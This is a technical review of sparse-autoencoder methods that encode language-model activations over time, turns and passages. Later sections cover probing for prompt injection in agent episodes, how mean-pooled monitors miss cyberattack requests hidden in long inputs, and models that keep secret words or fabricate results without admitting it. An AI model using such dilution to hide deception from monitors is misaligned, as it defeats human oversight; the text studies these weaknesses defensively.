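The values are variance explained. When all entries are available, Temporal Feature Analysis uses about 2,700 per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma. The top row shows how little a person would learn from looking at its 20 largest entries. That row is a less fair measure of efficiency, because a code that spreads a few directions over thousands of entries will always score worse when most of them are removed. Luo and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison partly because standard SAE measures assume a sparse code.

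The result in the bottom row is the more serious criticism, and it conflicts with the original results. In *Priors in Time*, the method matched a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. In Luo and colleagues' experiment on the same layer of the same model, the method explained 0.62 of the variance, compared with 0.73 for BatchTopK. An attention layer with a billion parameters may need more training than a dictionary with 75 million, so training both on the same number of tokens may have put the method at a disadvantage. The competition between the two parts could also have worked out poorly in the newer runs. Each team had more reason to get its own method working well, so an independent replication would be more informative than either result.

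The novel features were also harder to describe. Their explanation scores were 0.74 on Pythia and 0.78 on Gemma, compared with 0.91 and 0.87 for BatchTopK. The baselines had a small advantage because Luo and colleagues reported the highest of each baseline's scores for all features, slow features and fast features. Even so, the large gap on Pythia weakens the original paper's claim that the novel code keeps everything people value in an ordinary SAE.

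## Giving each feature its own memory

Luo and colleagues call their recurrent design a persistent SAE. It adds one number per feature, which sets how quickly the feature fades after it fires. The SAE learns this number during training, so nobody has to pick the slow features in advance.

### A fading average

The encoder is an ordinary BatchTopK encoder, which reads the current activation and produces a sparse list of new strengths, $a_j^{(t)}$. Each feature also has a state $h_j$, which starts at zero in every text and combines its previous value with the new strength:

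$$h_j^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)}$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from these states instead of from the new strengths:

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j h_j^{(t)} d_j$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999. When it is near 0, the feature behaves as it would in a token-level SAE. The factor $1-\lambda_j$ stops the state from growing without limit, so a feature that fires at strength 3 on every token settles at 3 for any value of $\lambda_j$.

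Training adjusts each $\lambda_j$ together with the encoder and decoder to reduce reconstruction error, and no term in the loss rewards memory. A feature's $\lambda$ rises if carrying the feature forward helps rebuild later activations, and falls if the leftover strength makes the reconstruction worse.

In the lease example, suppose "legal text" has $\lambda = 0.9$ and its state has settled at 3. At the next "the", the more specific feature displaces "legal text", whose new strength is 0 but whose state falls only to 2.7. Memory can also free up places in the sparsity budget. If "legal text" fires at strength 9 on every third token, its state stays between 2.7 and 3.3, so the decoder receives a nearly constant legal component from a third as many firings. The feature still has to keep firing, because the encoder receives only the current activation, not the state.

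However, a slow feature responds late. Starting from zero, a firing at strength 3 raises the state only to 0.3. When the text changes from the lease to a recipe, the state takes about 7 tokens to halve and 22 to fall to a tenth. During that time, the decoder keeps adding a legal component to activations that no longer contain one. The encoder can't speed up the decay, because new strengths are never negative. A change of subject can't reset the memory either, because each $\lambda$ is fixed after training. A long memory therefore reduces the error only for features whose signal rarely stops suddenly.

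### Most memories fade within a token

Without new firings, a state halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ tokens:

| $\lambda$ | Tokens to halve | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median on Pythia-160M) | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.44 (95th percentile on Pythia-160M) | 0.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.999 (the cap) | 693 | 99% | 70% |

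Each training sequence has 256 tokens. A state at the cap would keep 77% of its strength over a whole sequence, so training could hardly distinguish a memory of 700 tokens from a longer one. On Pythia-160M this limit matters little, since 95% of the features have a $\lambda$ below 0.44.

These short memories don't seem to be caused by the training setup. Starting every $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or at random values, gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15, and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. When all features had to share one $\lambda$, it settled at about 0.04, which is almost no memory.

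Memory also had little error to remove. When Luo and colleagues added past features to an ordinary SAE's reconstruction in the earlier experiment, the correction removed only 0.4% to 0.9% of the remaining error at a lag of one token. The encoder can usually detect a lasting concept again from the current activation, so a feature may have a low $\lambda$ even if its concept lasts for pages.

The slow features still contribute disproportionately to the states. On Pythia-160M, about half of the total strength of the states comes from the previous token, and on Gemma 2 2B, 65% to 70% does. This share is roughly the average $\lambda$, weighted by the strength of each feature's state. On Pythia, it is far above the median $\lambda$ of 0.13, so a minority of slower features must account for much of the total.

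Older language models had a similar distribution of timescales. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) examined an LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time and whose units learn how much to forget at each step. More than 90% of the units had timescales under 10 steps, with a tail reaching 150. The paper treats this as a training bias and corrects it by assigning longer timescales to some units. A persistent SAE's learned timescales may also reflect what helps the training objective more than how long concepts last in text.

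*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) provides independent evidence from ordinary SAE features. It measures how many consecutive tokens a feature stays on, for the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average run grew from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When the token positions were shuffled within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the growth comes from the order of the text and not from how often the features fire. Such short runs are consistent with the short learned memories, but they may also reflect token-level SAEs breaking up signals that last longer.

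Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that activations far apart in a text resemble each other more in deeper layers. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *Priors in Time* that deeper layers discard context. However, when they subtracted each text's average activation, the similarity stopped growing around the middle of the network.

Features generally had longer memories in larger language models, with the median $\lambda$ across ten models rising from 0.125 on Pythia-160M to 0.338 on Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to follow long-range dependencies. But every dictionary had 16,384 features and a budget of 20, and a dictionary that is small for its model may contain broader features, which would tend to last longer. Using larger dictionaries for larger models would help separate the two explanations.

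### Twenty new firings, hundreds of active states

Persistent SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as BatchTopK SAEs on both models. In an earlier version of the paper, the persistent SAE explained 66% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, so the Gemma result seems to depend on the details of training.

The sparsity budget limits only the new strengths. About 22 features fire per token, but the decoder reads every state that is still above zero, which is about 476 on Pythia and 560 on Gemma. To measure how much these leftovers contribute, Luo and colleagues applied the same limit on entries as in their comparison with Temporal Feature Analysis. On Gemma, the variance explained was:

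| Entries the decoder can read | BatchTopK | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| 40 | 0.729 | 0.718 |
| 80 | 0.729 | 0.725 |
| All | 0.729 | 0.725 |

Most of the leftover states contribute almost nothing, so having hundreds of them active is less of a problem than it seems. Still, the persistent SAE needs somewhat more entries than BatchTopK to reach the same accuracy, and it fires slightly more features per token (22.6 against 19.7). Memory therefore changes how the dictionary is organised but does not make it more accurate.

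### What the slow features follow

Luo and colleagues call the 164 features with the highest $\lambda$ (the top 1%) "slow" and the half with the lowest $\lambda$ "fast". The slow features they list for Gemma include cosmology, separatist conflict and self-acceptance in personal stories. The fast ones include the phrase "all of" and the word "In" at the start of a sentence. The slow examples have a $\lambda$ between 0.77 and 0.92, so their states halve in about 3 to 8 tokens, which is still short compared with a document.

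Slower features also fire more often at punctuation and conjunctions than the frequency of those tokens would predict. These tokens often separate or connect parts of a text. A feature that updates there might be responding to the clause the model has just read, but firing rates alone aren't enough to show this.

To test whether slow features follow the subject of a text, the researchers joined exam questions from different MMLU subjects and trained a probe to identify the subject at every token. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct case above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The slowest features did nearly as well as the same number of features chosen using the subject labels. On Gemma, the probe scored 0.80 with the slowest 1% of features, 0.83 with the whole dictionary, and 0.56 with a random 1%.

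Part of this success must come from averaging itself. All tokens in a segment have the same label, so an average over recent tokens reduces noise whatever the features are. Smoothness has the same problem, as a rearrangement of the recurrence shows:

$$h_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)} = (1-\lambda_j)\big(a_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)}\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the state moves only a tenth of the way towards the new strength at each token. Bhalla and colleagues introduced a smoothness measure on which lower scores are smoother. The slow states scored 0.03 on Gemma and 0.05 on Pythia, while the other SAEs scored 0.13 to 0.15. The new strengths of the same slow features scored 0.26 and 0.21, which is less smooth than the features of an ordinary SAE, so the steadiness comes from the memory and not from the encoder.

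An obvious alternative is to take a trained BatchTopK SAE and apply the same fading average to its features afterwards. Luo and colleagues tried this on Gemma, with one $\lambda$ for all features or a separate one learned for each. They also retrained the decoder to work with the averaged features:

| Code | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no averaging | 0.73 | 0.52 (random) | 0.79 |
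| Averaged, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.60 (random) | 0.85 |
| Averaged, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.64 (random) | 0.91 |
| Averaged, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.12 | 0.65 (random) | 0.87 |
| Averaged, learned $\lambda$ | 0.73 | 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

With the full dictionary, simple averaging at $\lambda = 0.9$ identified the subject best, with a score of 0.91. The averaged code reconstructs activations badly, but someone can use it to track the subject and keep the original code for reconstruction. This takes less compute than training a new SAE and works with any published dictionary.

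The persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the information in 164 features that a person could inspect. The comparison with fixed averaging exaggerates this advantage somewhat, because it compares the slowest features of one dictionary with random features of another. The row with learned $\lambda$ is a better test because it also uses the slowest features. Its low score suggests that the encoder has to be trained together with the memories, but those memories may have been too short to average much. A further test could rank the BatchTopK features by the persistence index, which measures how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts, and then average the top 1% at $\lambda = 0.9$.

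### Reading recorded agent episodes

Luo and colleagues also tried the method on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on these instructions hundreds of tokens after reading them, and a monitor may need to retain evidence of the injection until then.

The researchers took recorded episodes from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel. The agent was Llama 3.3 70B, and a separate model, Gemma 2 2B, read the recordings. Some episodes contained an injection, and of these the researchers kept only the failed attacks, because a successful attack often ends in an obviously malicious action that a monitor could detect without recognising the injection.

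They trained a probe on each kind of code at the last token of the untrusted passage, then applied it unchanged to tokens up to 350 positions later. Probes on fast features and on ordinary SAE features detected the injection with more than 90% accuracy close to the passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on. The slow features remained informative over the full 350 tokens.

Memory alone is unlikely to explain this. The slowest Gemma feature the paper lists has a $\lambda$ of 0.92, so less than a trillionth of its state would survive 350 tokens without new firings. The slow features probably kept firing after the injection, as Luo and colleagues suggest. For example, the agent might mention the planted instruction or explain why it won't follow it. A feature that responds to such remarks would be useful to a monitor, but it would be detecting the aftermath of the attack rather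 than retaining a trace of the attack itself.

The test also puts token-level codes at a disadvantage. These codes change with every word, so a probe trained at one position may fail later even if the information is still there. Training probes at the later positions would test whether it is. The comparison also omits the averaged BatchTopK features that tracked subjects so well. A monitor could instead store the highest score a token-level probe has given so far, which would preserve alarms indefinitely, including false ones.

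A second experiment tested whether the slow features affect the reading model's judgement. The researchers cut each episode off at various distances after the untrusted passage and asked Gemma whether to flag it for prompt injection. They took the 128 features with the largest probe weights, combined their directions, and added or subtracted the result at the last token of the question. Slow features moved the answer in the expected direction at every distance, and more strongly than any other code. The other codes had effects near zero or in the wrong direction.

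This is evidence that the slow features' directions affect Gemma's answers, but it barely tests memory. The researchers made the edit after the question, just before Gemma answered, so the signal didn't have to survive the intervening text. The direction might also make Gemma more likely to say "yes" to any question, which they could check by asking whether the episode is safe. The steering also shifted verdicts that were close to guesses to begin with, as an earlier version of the paper gives them an AUC of 0.51.

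Llama had finished every episode before Gemma read it, so none of the edits could affect the agent. Testing whether slow features influence an agent's actions would require training a persistent SAE on the agent's own activations and steering the agent during a task.

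## Dictionaries trained on the average of a conversation turn

A persistent SAE still produces a code at every token, so someone investigating a long conversation has as many codes to read as before. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes this problem in the company's own safety work. Even a short transcript can yield thousands of active features, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. Der and colleagues report an approach there that gives each turn (one message by the user or the assistant) a single code.

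### One vector per turn

The SAE's input is the average activation over the set $T$ of token positions in the turn:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

The SAE has an ordinary BatchTopK encoder and is trained to minimise the usual squared reconstruction error. The average has the same dimension as a single activation, so only the input to the SAE has to change.

One turn in the test data is a 351-token outline for a blog post about car safety. With a budget of 128 features per input, a token-level SAE describes this turn with about 351 × 128 = 44,928 nonzero strengths, and a turn-averaged SAE describes it with about 128. Pooling the token-level codes and keeping the top 128 gives an equally short list, but that list omits any topic the token-level codes had already dropped.

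Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 features. The main experiments used only assistant turns and a layer about 70% of the way through the model. The data contained about 1.58 million of these turns, averaging about 168 tokens each, for a total of 266 million tokens. One pass over the averages took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

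The feature budget stays about the same however long the turn is, so a 30,000-token report gets roughly as many features as a one-line answer. The average also can't be computed until the turn is complete. A monitor that has to act while the model is still writing would need a running average, which the SAE wasn't trained on.

### What averaging removes

Der and colleagues compare the average to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly changing parts of a signal and removes the quickly changing ones. As in the earlier ten-token example, a topic keeps its full strength in the average, while a word present at three of 168 tokens keeps only about 2% of its strength. Most word-level detail is therefore lost before the input reaches the SAE, so features for it would add little to the dictionary.

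The average is an extreme low-pass filter, because it keeps only the constant component. If an assistant starts friendly and ends hostile, the average contains some of both, as it would if the assistant alternated between the two. The average may capture the change itself only if the model represents it in single activations, for example as a feature for "this conversation is turning hostile".

Some word-level detail also survives averaging. A phrase repeated throughout a turn remains in the average just as the topic does, and *Beyond Token Scale* points out that an SAE trained on averages still has to reconstruct any wording or formatting that remains. In a ten-token answer, each token makes up a tenth of the average, so short turns are a poor test of whether a feature captures more than vocabulary.

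### Reconstruction at two levels

The table gives the squared error as a share of the squared length of the input:

| SAE | Error on single tokens | Error on turn averages | Features | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 1.799 | 0.097 | 32,768 | 128 |
| Token-level | 0.162 | 0.355 | 32,768 | 128 |
| Nested | 0.167 | 0.116 | 16,384 + 16,384 | 128 |
| Nested, smaller inner part | 0.169 | 0.120 | 8,192 + 24,576 | 128 |
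| Decoupled | 0.212 | 0.128 | 16,384 + 16,384 | 64 + 64 |

A token-level SAE reconstructs turn averages with an error of 0.355, compared with 0.097 for an SAE trained on them, which confirms that averages are unusual inputs for the token-level SAE. The mismatch is far worse when a turn-averaged SAE is applied to single tokens. Its error is 1.799, and always returning zero would give 1.0, so it is useless on single tokens.

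These errors can't be compared with normalised errors that leave out the average activation. If turns have a lot in common, even an SAE that returned the same vector for every turn would have a low error here. Comparisons within each column are still fair.

The lower rows of the table come from two designs that keep both levels. The decoupled design splits each activation into the turn's average and the remainder,

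$$x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x})$$

and trains a separate SAE on each part. The reconstruction at a token is the sum of the two outputs. This separates the levels completely, but it also breaks the causal link between them. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to every activation in the turn, to test what a turn-level feature does. The average rises by $v$ and so does every $x_t$, so the remainder doesn't change, and neither do the token-level features at that layer. The two SAEs also have to share the budget, which helps explain why the errors are higher.

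The nested design uses one SAE for both jobs. It resembles a two-level Matryoshka SAE, except that the inner dictionary has to rebuild the turn's average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \alpha\, \big\|\bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}_{1:h}\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\bar{x}}_{1:h}$ is the reconstruction of the average from the first $h$ features, and Der and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 4. The nested SAE is almost as accurate on tokens as the token-level one (0.167 against 0.162) and loses a little accuracy on averages. An inner feature can still fire on a single word, because the loss requires only that the inner features can reconstruct an average when they receive one.

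An SAE's error also depends on which speaker's turns it was trained on. For later experiments, Der and colleagues trained SAEs at four other layers. At the deepest of these, an SAE trained only on assistant turns had an error of 0.272 on user turns. Training on both speakers' turns reduced this to 0.101 without increasing the error on assistant turns.

### A wrong answer to a number puzzle

Anthropic introduces the method with an example in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest token-level features concern digits and arithmetic. In the turn-averaged SAE, a feature for "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" activates, along with a broader feature for confidently stated mathematical errors.

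This example doesn't establish that a feature can recognise a wrong answer, which would be a real step beyond vocabulary. The texts that strongly activate the first feature include two more wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle would get the same description as a feature for the error. Changing 95 to 88 and checking whether the feature turns off would settle the question. The broader feature is better evidence because it also activates on a false claim about prime numbers.

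On the 351-token outline, the turn-averaged SAE found features for car advice, regulatory compliance and outlines with Roman numerals. The pooled token-level features included one for outline formatting and one for the word "design".

Der and colleagues also tried documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of the average training turn, and treated each as one span. On a 26,920-token investment report, the turn-averaged features covered macroeconomics, which the token-level features missed. On a 30,023-token paper about drawing blades of grass in real time, the turn-averaged features covered computer graphics and video games, which the token-level features also missed. But the turn-averaged features included deep learning and AI research too, which are unexpected for this paper and may just be the closest features the dictionary has to "academic computing paper". Der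 and colleagues count AI research among the concepts the token-level SAE missed, so some of the apparent advantage could come from false positives. They selected these two documents by hand from about 50.

### Judged comparisons

For a more systematic test, a Claude model summarised each of 2,000 unseen turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, persona and intent. The same model then judged lists of feature descriptions. To test discrimination, it had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the list. To test coverage, it compared lists in pairs or ranked all five by how completely they described the summary. A final measure used an embedding model instead of a judge to compute how similar the descriptions were to the summary.

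| Features | Right turn out of ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank of five (lower is better) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

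Turn-averaged features gave the best coverage on all three measures, and maximum-pooled token features were best at identifying the turn. This makes sense because rare words are the easiest way to recognise a particular text, and averaging removes them. Most of the other rankings differ between measures. For example, the nested SAE with sum pooling ranks fourth according to the judge and second by embedding similarity.

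The 87.9% includes easy wins over the nested SAE. Against maximum-pooled token features alone, the turn-averaged SAE won 79.7% of the time, or 74.8% in a separate check of the judge. The result also depends heavily on which model is the judge. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, chose the turn-averaged features in 67.8% of cases. When the researchers wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, Haiku's figure rose to 84.4%, while the figure for the main judge, Sonnet 4.6, fell to 50.6%, about chance. Der and colleagues treat Sonnet's result in that setting as unreliable, which is reasonable since the other three results agree on the direction.

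I would worry more about the descriptions. Claude described turn-averaged features from whole turns with one strength each, but described token-level features from texts with individual tokens highlighted. Many token-level descriptions therefore begin with "tokens in" or name a particular word, so they will match an abstract summary badly even if the feature follows the topic of the whole turn. Describing the pooled token features from whole turns too would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

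Both turn-averaged and token-level SAEs contain features for character traits. Der and colleagues prompted Qwen to be evil, to make things up or to flatter, then looked for features that were much stronger than under the opposite prompt. For flattery, the turn-averaged list included compliments and enthusiastic agreement, and the token-level list included encouraging phrases. For making things up, the top turn-averaged feature was for the assistant declining to predict uncertain events, which is close to the opposite. Earlier work on "persona vectors", which inspired turn averaging, found a single direction for each trait by subtracting average activations. An SAE finds directions without anyone naming a trait first, but someone still has to identify which directions correspond to a given trait.

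### Attribution graphs with turns as nodes

An attribution graph tries to show which active features influenced the output for one particular text, which a list of active features doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs whose nodes are active features, input tokens, possible output tokens and "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. An edge estimates how much one node contributes to another. For example, when a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature for saying "DAG".

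These graphs grow with the length of the text. In a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, 128 features per token at four layers give 128,000 possible nodes, while 128 features per turn give 5,120. Der and colleagues define the edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in another as

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t)$$

where $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, $\hat{d}_A$ is its direction scaled to length one, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which measures how much a small change at token $t$ would affect $B$'s average input over its turn.

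Suppose the source turn has three tokens, and a small push along $A$'s direction at each of them would change $B$ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.2. Turn averaging loses the information about where a feature fires, so a turn-averaged feature has the same strength at every token, say 2, and the edge is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A token-level feature with strengths 0, 6 and 0 has the same average strength, but its edge is (6 × 0.3)/3 = 0.6 because it fires at the token where $B$ is most sensitive.

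To test whether turn-level graphs can identify which instruction mattered, the researchers gave Qwen a 12-paragraph system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and eight questions that each concerned one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than with a neutral question in every case, but the increases were small. For a multiplication problem, the share of the paragraph on showing one's work rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Token-level and nested features did about equally well, so the test shows that turn-level graphs work but not that they work better. It also doesn't show whether the relevant paragraph gained more than the other eleven.

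In a 14-turn conversation, the assistant first refuses harmful requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the turn-averaged graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and the researchers picked out a chain of features by hand. The chain runs from safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons, through jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), to repetitive text. The token-level graph instead led back to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", and had no feature for adversarial prompts.

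This chain is much easier to read, but it is one hand-built example. The token-level SAE at another layer did have several jailbreak features, so their absence here may be specific to this layer's dictionary. The conversation comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which predates this version of Qwen, so a different chatbot wrote the nonsense. The graph describes how Qwen processes that text, not why the original chatbot produced it.

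To test the edges, Der and colleagues added each source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations, for all three kinds of SAE. The direction of the change almost always matched the sign of the edge. The size of the change correlated with the edge weight, but less strongly for turn-averaged features than for the others, and less strongly in longer conversations. Even exact estimates would not correlate perfectly, because edge weights include the feature's strength, while the researchers added the same amount for every feature.

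Two further scores measure how much the features leave unexplained. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output. Replacement, a stricter score, is the share of whole paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. At every conversation length, the nested SAE scored highest on both, followed by the token-level SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE. The graphs that are easiest to read therefore account for the least of the model's computation. The nested SAE looks like the better compromise for tracing causes, although its feature lists did poorly with the judge.

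Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so their attribution graphs include the information that attention carries between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. This is another gap that matters for conversations, because information passes from one turn to another only through attention. A turn-level graph built this way can show that an earlier jailbreak prompt contributed to a reply, but not why the model attended to that prompt.

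### How a long turn can hide a short passage

If an agent writes a 2,000-token message and 20 of those tokens reveal that it faked a result, the revealing passage gets 1% of the weight in the average. Whether this matters depends on how the length of the signal compares with the length of the window. Suppose a signal of strength $c$ is present on $s$ neighbouring tokens, each token has independent noise of size $\sigma$, and a window of $w$ tokens covers as much of the signal as possible. The ratio of signal to noise in the average is then

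$$\frac{c\sqrt{w}}{\sigma} \;\text{ if } w \le s, \qquad \frac{c\,s}{\sigma\sqrt{w}} \;\text{ if } w > s$$

so it rises until the window is as long as the signal and falls after that. With noise of size 2:

| Window | Signal of strength 1 on 16 tokens | Signal of strength 4 on one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 tokens | 2 | 0.5 |
| 256 tokens | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found both patterns in a real model, Qwen3-8B, using natural language autoencoders instead of SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, but they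 can reveal information missing from the original model's output. Bazzani and Mossing gave the describing model activations averaged over windows of different widths.

One test used versions of Qwen trained to keep a secret word. The descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and the chance of recovering it fell steadily as the window grew. Another test used cases where Qwen lacked information it needed to complete a clerical task and made up an answer without admitting it. The descriptions were about equally likely to mention the fabrication at any token of the made-up passage. Detection improved as the window widened, then got worse once the window extended beyond that passage.

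This is good evidence that no single width suits every property, though the fabrication results varied a lot between training runs. The researchers also knew where the fabrication was and centred the window on it. A turn-averaged SAE's window can't be centred this way, because the turn's boundaries depend on who is speaking. The averages also differ slightly, because Bazzani and Mossing first scaled each activation to length one, whereas a plain turn average gives more weight to tokens with large activations.

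Training on averages helps somewhat. When a quarter of the training examples were averages over 4 to 256 tokens, the describing model was better at recovering secret words and artificially added concepts from wide windows. But it still can't describe a signal that averaging has nearly erased.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how bad dilution can get. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts, then hid such requests in source code that filled nearly all of the model's million-token limit:

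| Probe | Short attacks missed | Hidden attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over ten-token averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Even learned attention weights didn't prevent the dilution, because the many harmless tokens together outweighed the few harmful ones. Taking the maximum over single tokens found nearly all the hidden attacks but caused more false alarms, and some variants caused far more. Averaging over ten tokens and then taking the maximum missed few attacks and raised few false alarms. The same approach could work for SAEs, with one code per short window and the maximum of each feature over the turn. If the windows didn't overlap, the 351-token outline would need 36 codes instead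 of one, about a tenth as many as a token-level SAE produces.

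## Dictionaries trained on passages and their neighbours

Encoding each short window separately requires a dictionary trained on windows of about that size. *Beyond Token Scale* trains several dictionaries on passages of 32 to 512 tokens from ordinary documents. It also drops the assumption behind turn-averaged SAEs that a code should reconstruct its own input, including any repeated wording. If the SAE has to predict the next passage instead, encoding a repeated phrase helps only when the next passage uses it too.

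### Three targets for the same input

The researchers took two adjacent passages, A and B, from a document and ran each through the language model separately. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations of the two passages, and let $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ be the output of a BatchTopK SAE that receives $\mu_A$. The paper compares three "chunk-level" SAEs, which differ in what this output has to match. (The formulas leave out scaling constants and the term that revives dead features.)

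A Mean-Chunk SAE rebuilds the average it was given, much like a turn-averaged SAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2$$

A Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of the adjacent passage, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\Big]$$

A Joint-Chunk SAE does both jobs with one code. The whole dictionary of $m$ features rebuilds the input, and the first half of it also has to predict the neighbour:

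$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\hat{y}_{1:m}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\hat{y}_{1:m/2}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the overall average, which puts the easy task and the hard one on the same scale. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.25$, so the neighbour gets a fifth of the weight.

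Running the model on each passage separately prevents attention from carrying information from A into the activations of B. If the model read the document straight through, predicting A from B would partly consist of copying that information.

The activations come from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an Alibaba model without chat training. Every dictionary has 65,536 features and a budget of 128 active features. For comparison, the researchers also trained a token-level BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, which Bhalla and colleagues designed to keep features steady between adjacent tokens. All five SAEs were trained on the same billion tokens of the Pile. The chunk-level SAEs received those tokens as about 5 million passages averaging 198 tokens each, so they had about 200 times fewer training examples than the token-level SAEs.

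### Why predicting a neighbour favours the subject

Suppose the average of a lease passage has a subject component of 3 and a wording component of +1 if the passage says "tenant" or −1 if it says "lessee". The next passage is about the same lease but is equally likely to use either word, whichever one the first passage used.

| What the code contains | Error on its own passage | Expected error on the neighbour |
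|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 1 | 1 |
| Subject and wording | 0 | 2 |

The wording feature removes all the remaining error for Mean-Chunk. But in Cross-Chunk it predicts the wrong word half the time, which doubles the error, so the best Cross-Chunk code leaves wording out.

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, prove a general version of this. If two halves of a document are independent once the topic $y$ is known, the best prediction of one half from the other under squared error is

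$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_B \mid A] = \sum_y P(y \mid A)\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_B \mid y]$$

In this formula, the words of passage A affect the prediction only by changing the probabilities of the topics.

Adjacent passages are not fully independent given the topic, because the cut may fall in the middle of a sentence, and names and phrases carry over. In the lease example, if the wording of neighbours has correlation $\rho$, the best prediction multiplies the wording component by $\rho$ and explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the neighbour's wording. If a writer uses "tenant" throughout, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the wording feature is worth keeping. "Topic" in the theorem therefore covers anything the passages share, including the language, the file format and the author's habits.

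The idea predates SAEs. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) argued that parts of a signal that are further apart share less information, so a model must capture more global structure to predict one from the other. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) trained a search model called Contriever to match random excerpts from the same document. Unlike these methods, Cross-Chunk passes the information through a sparse code and has no mismatched examples to push apart.

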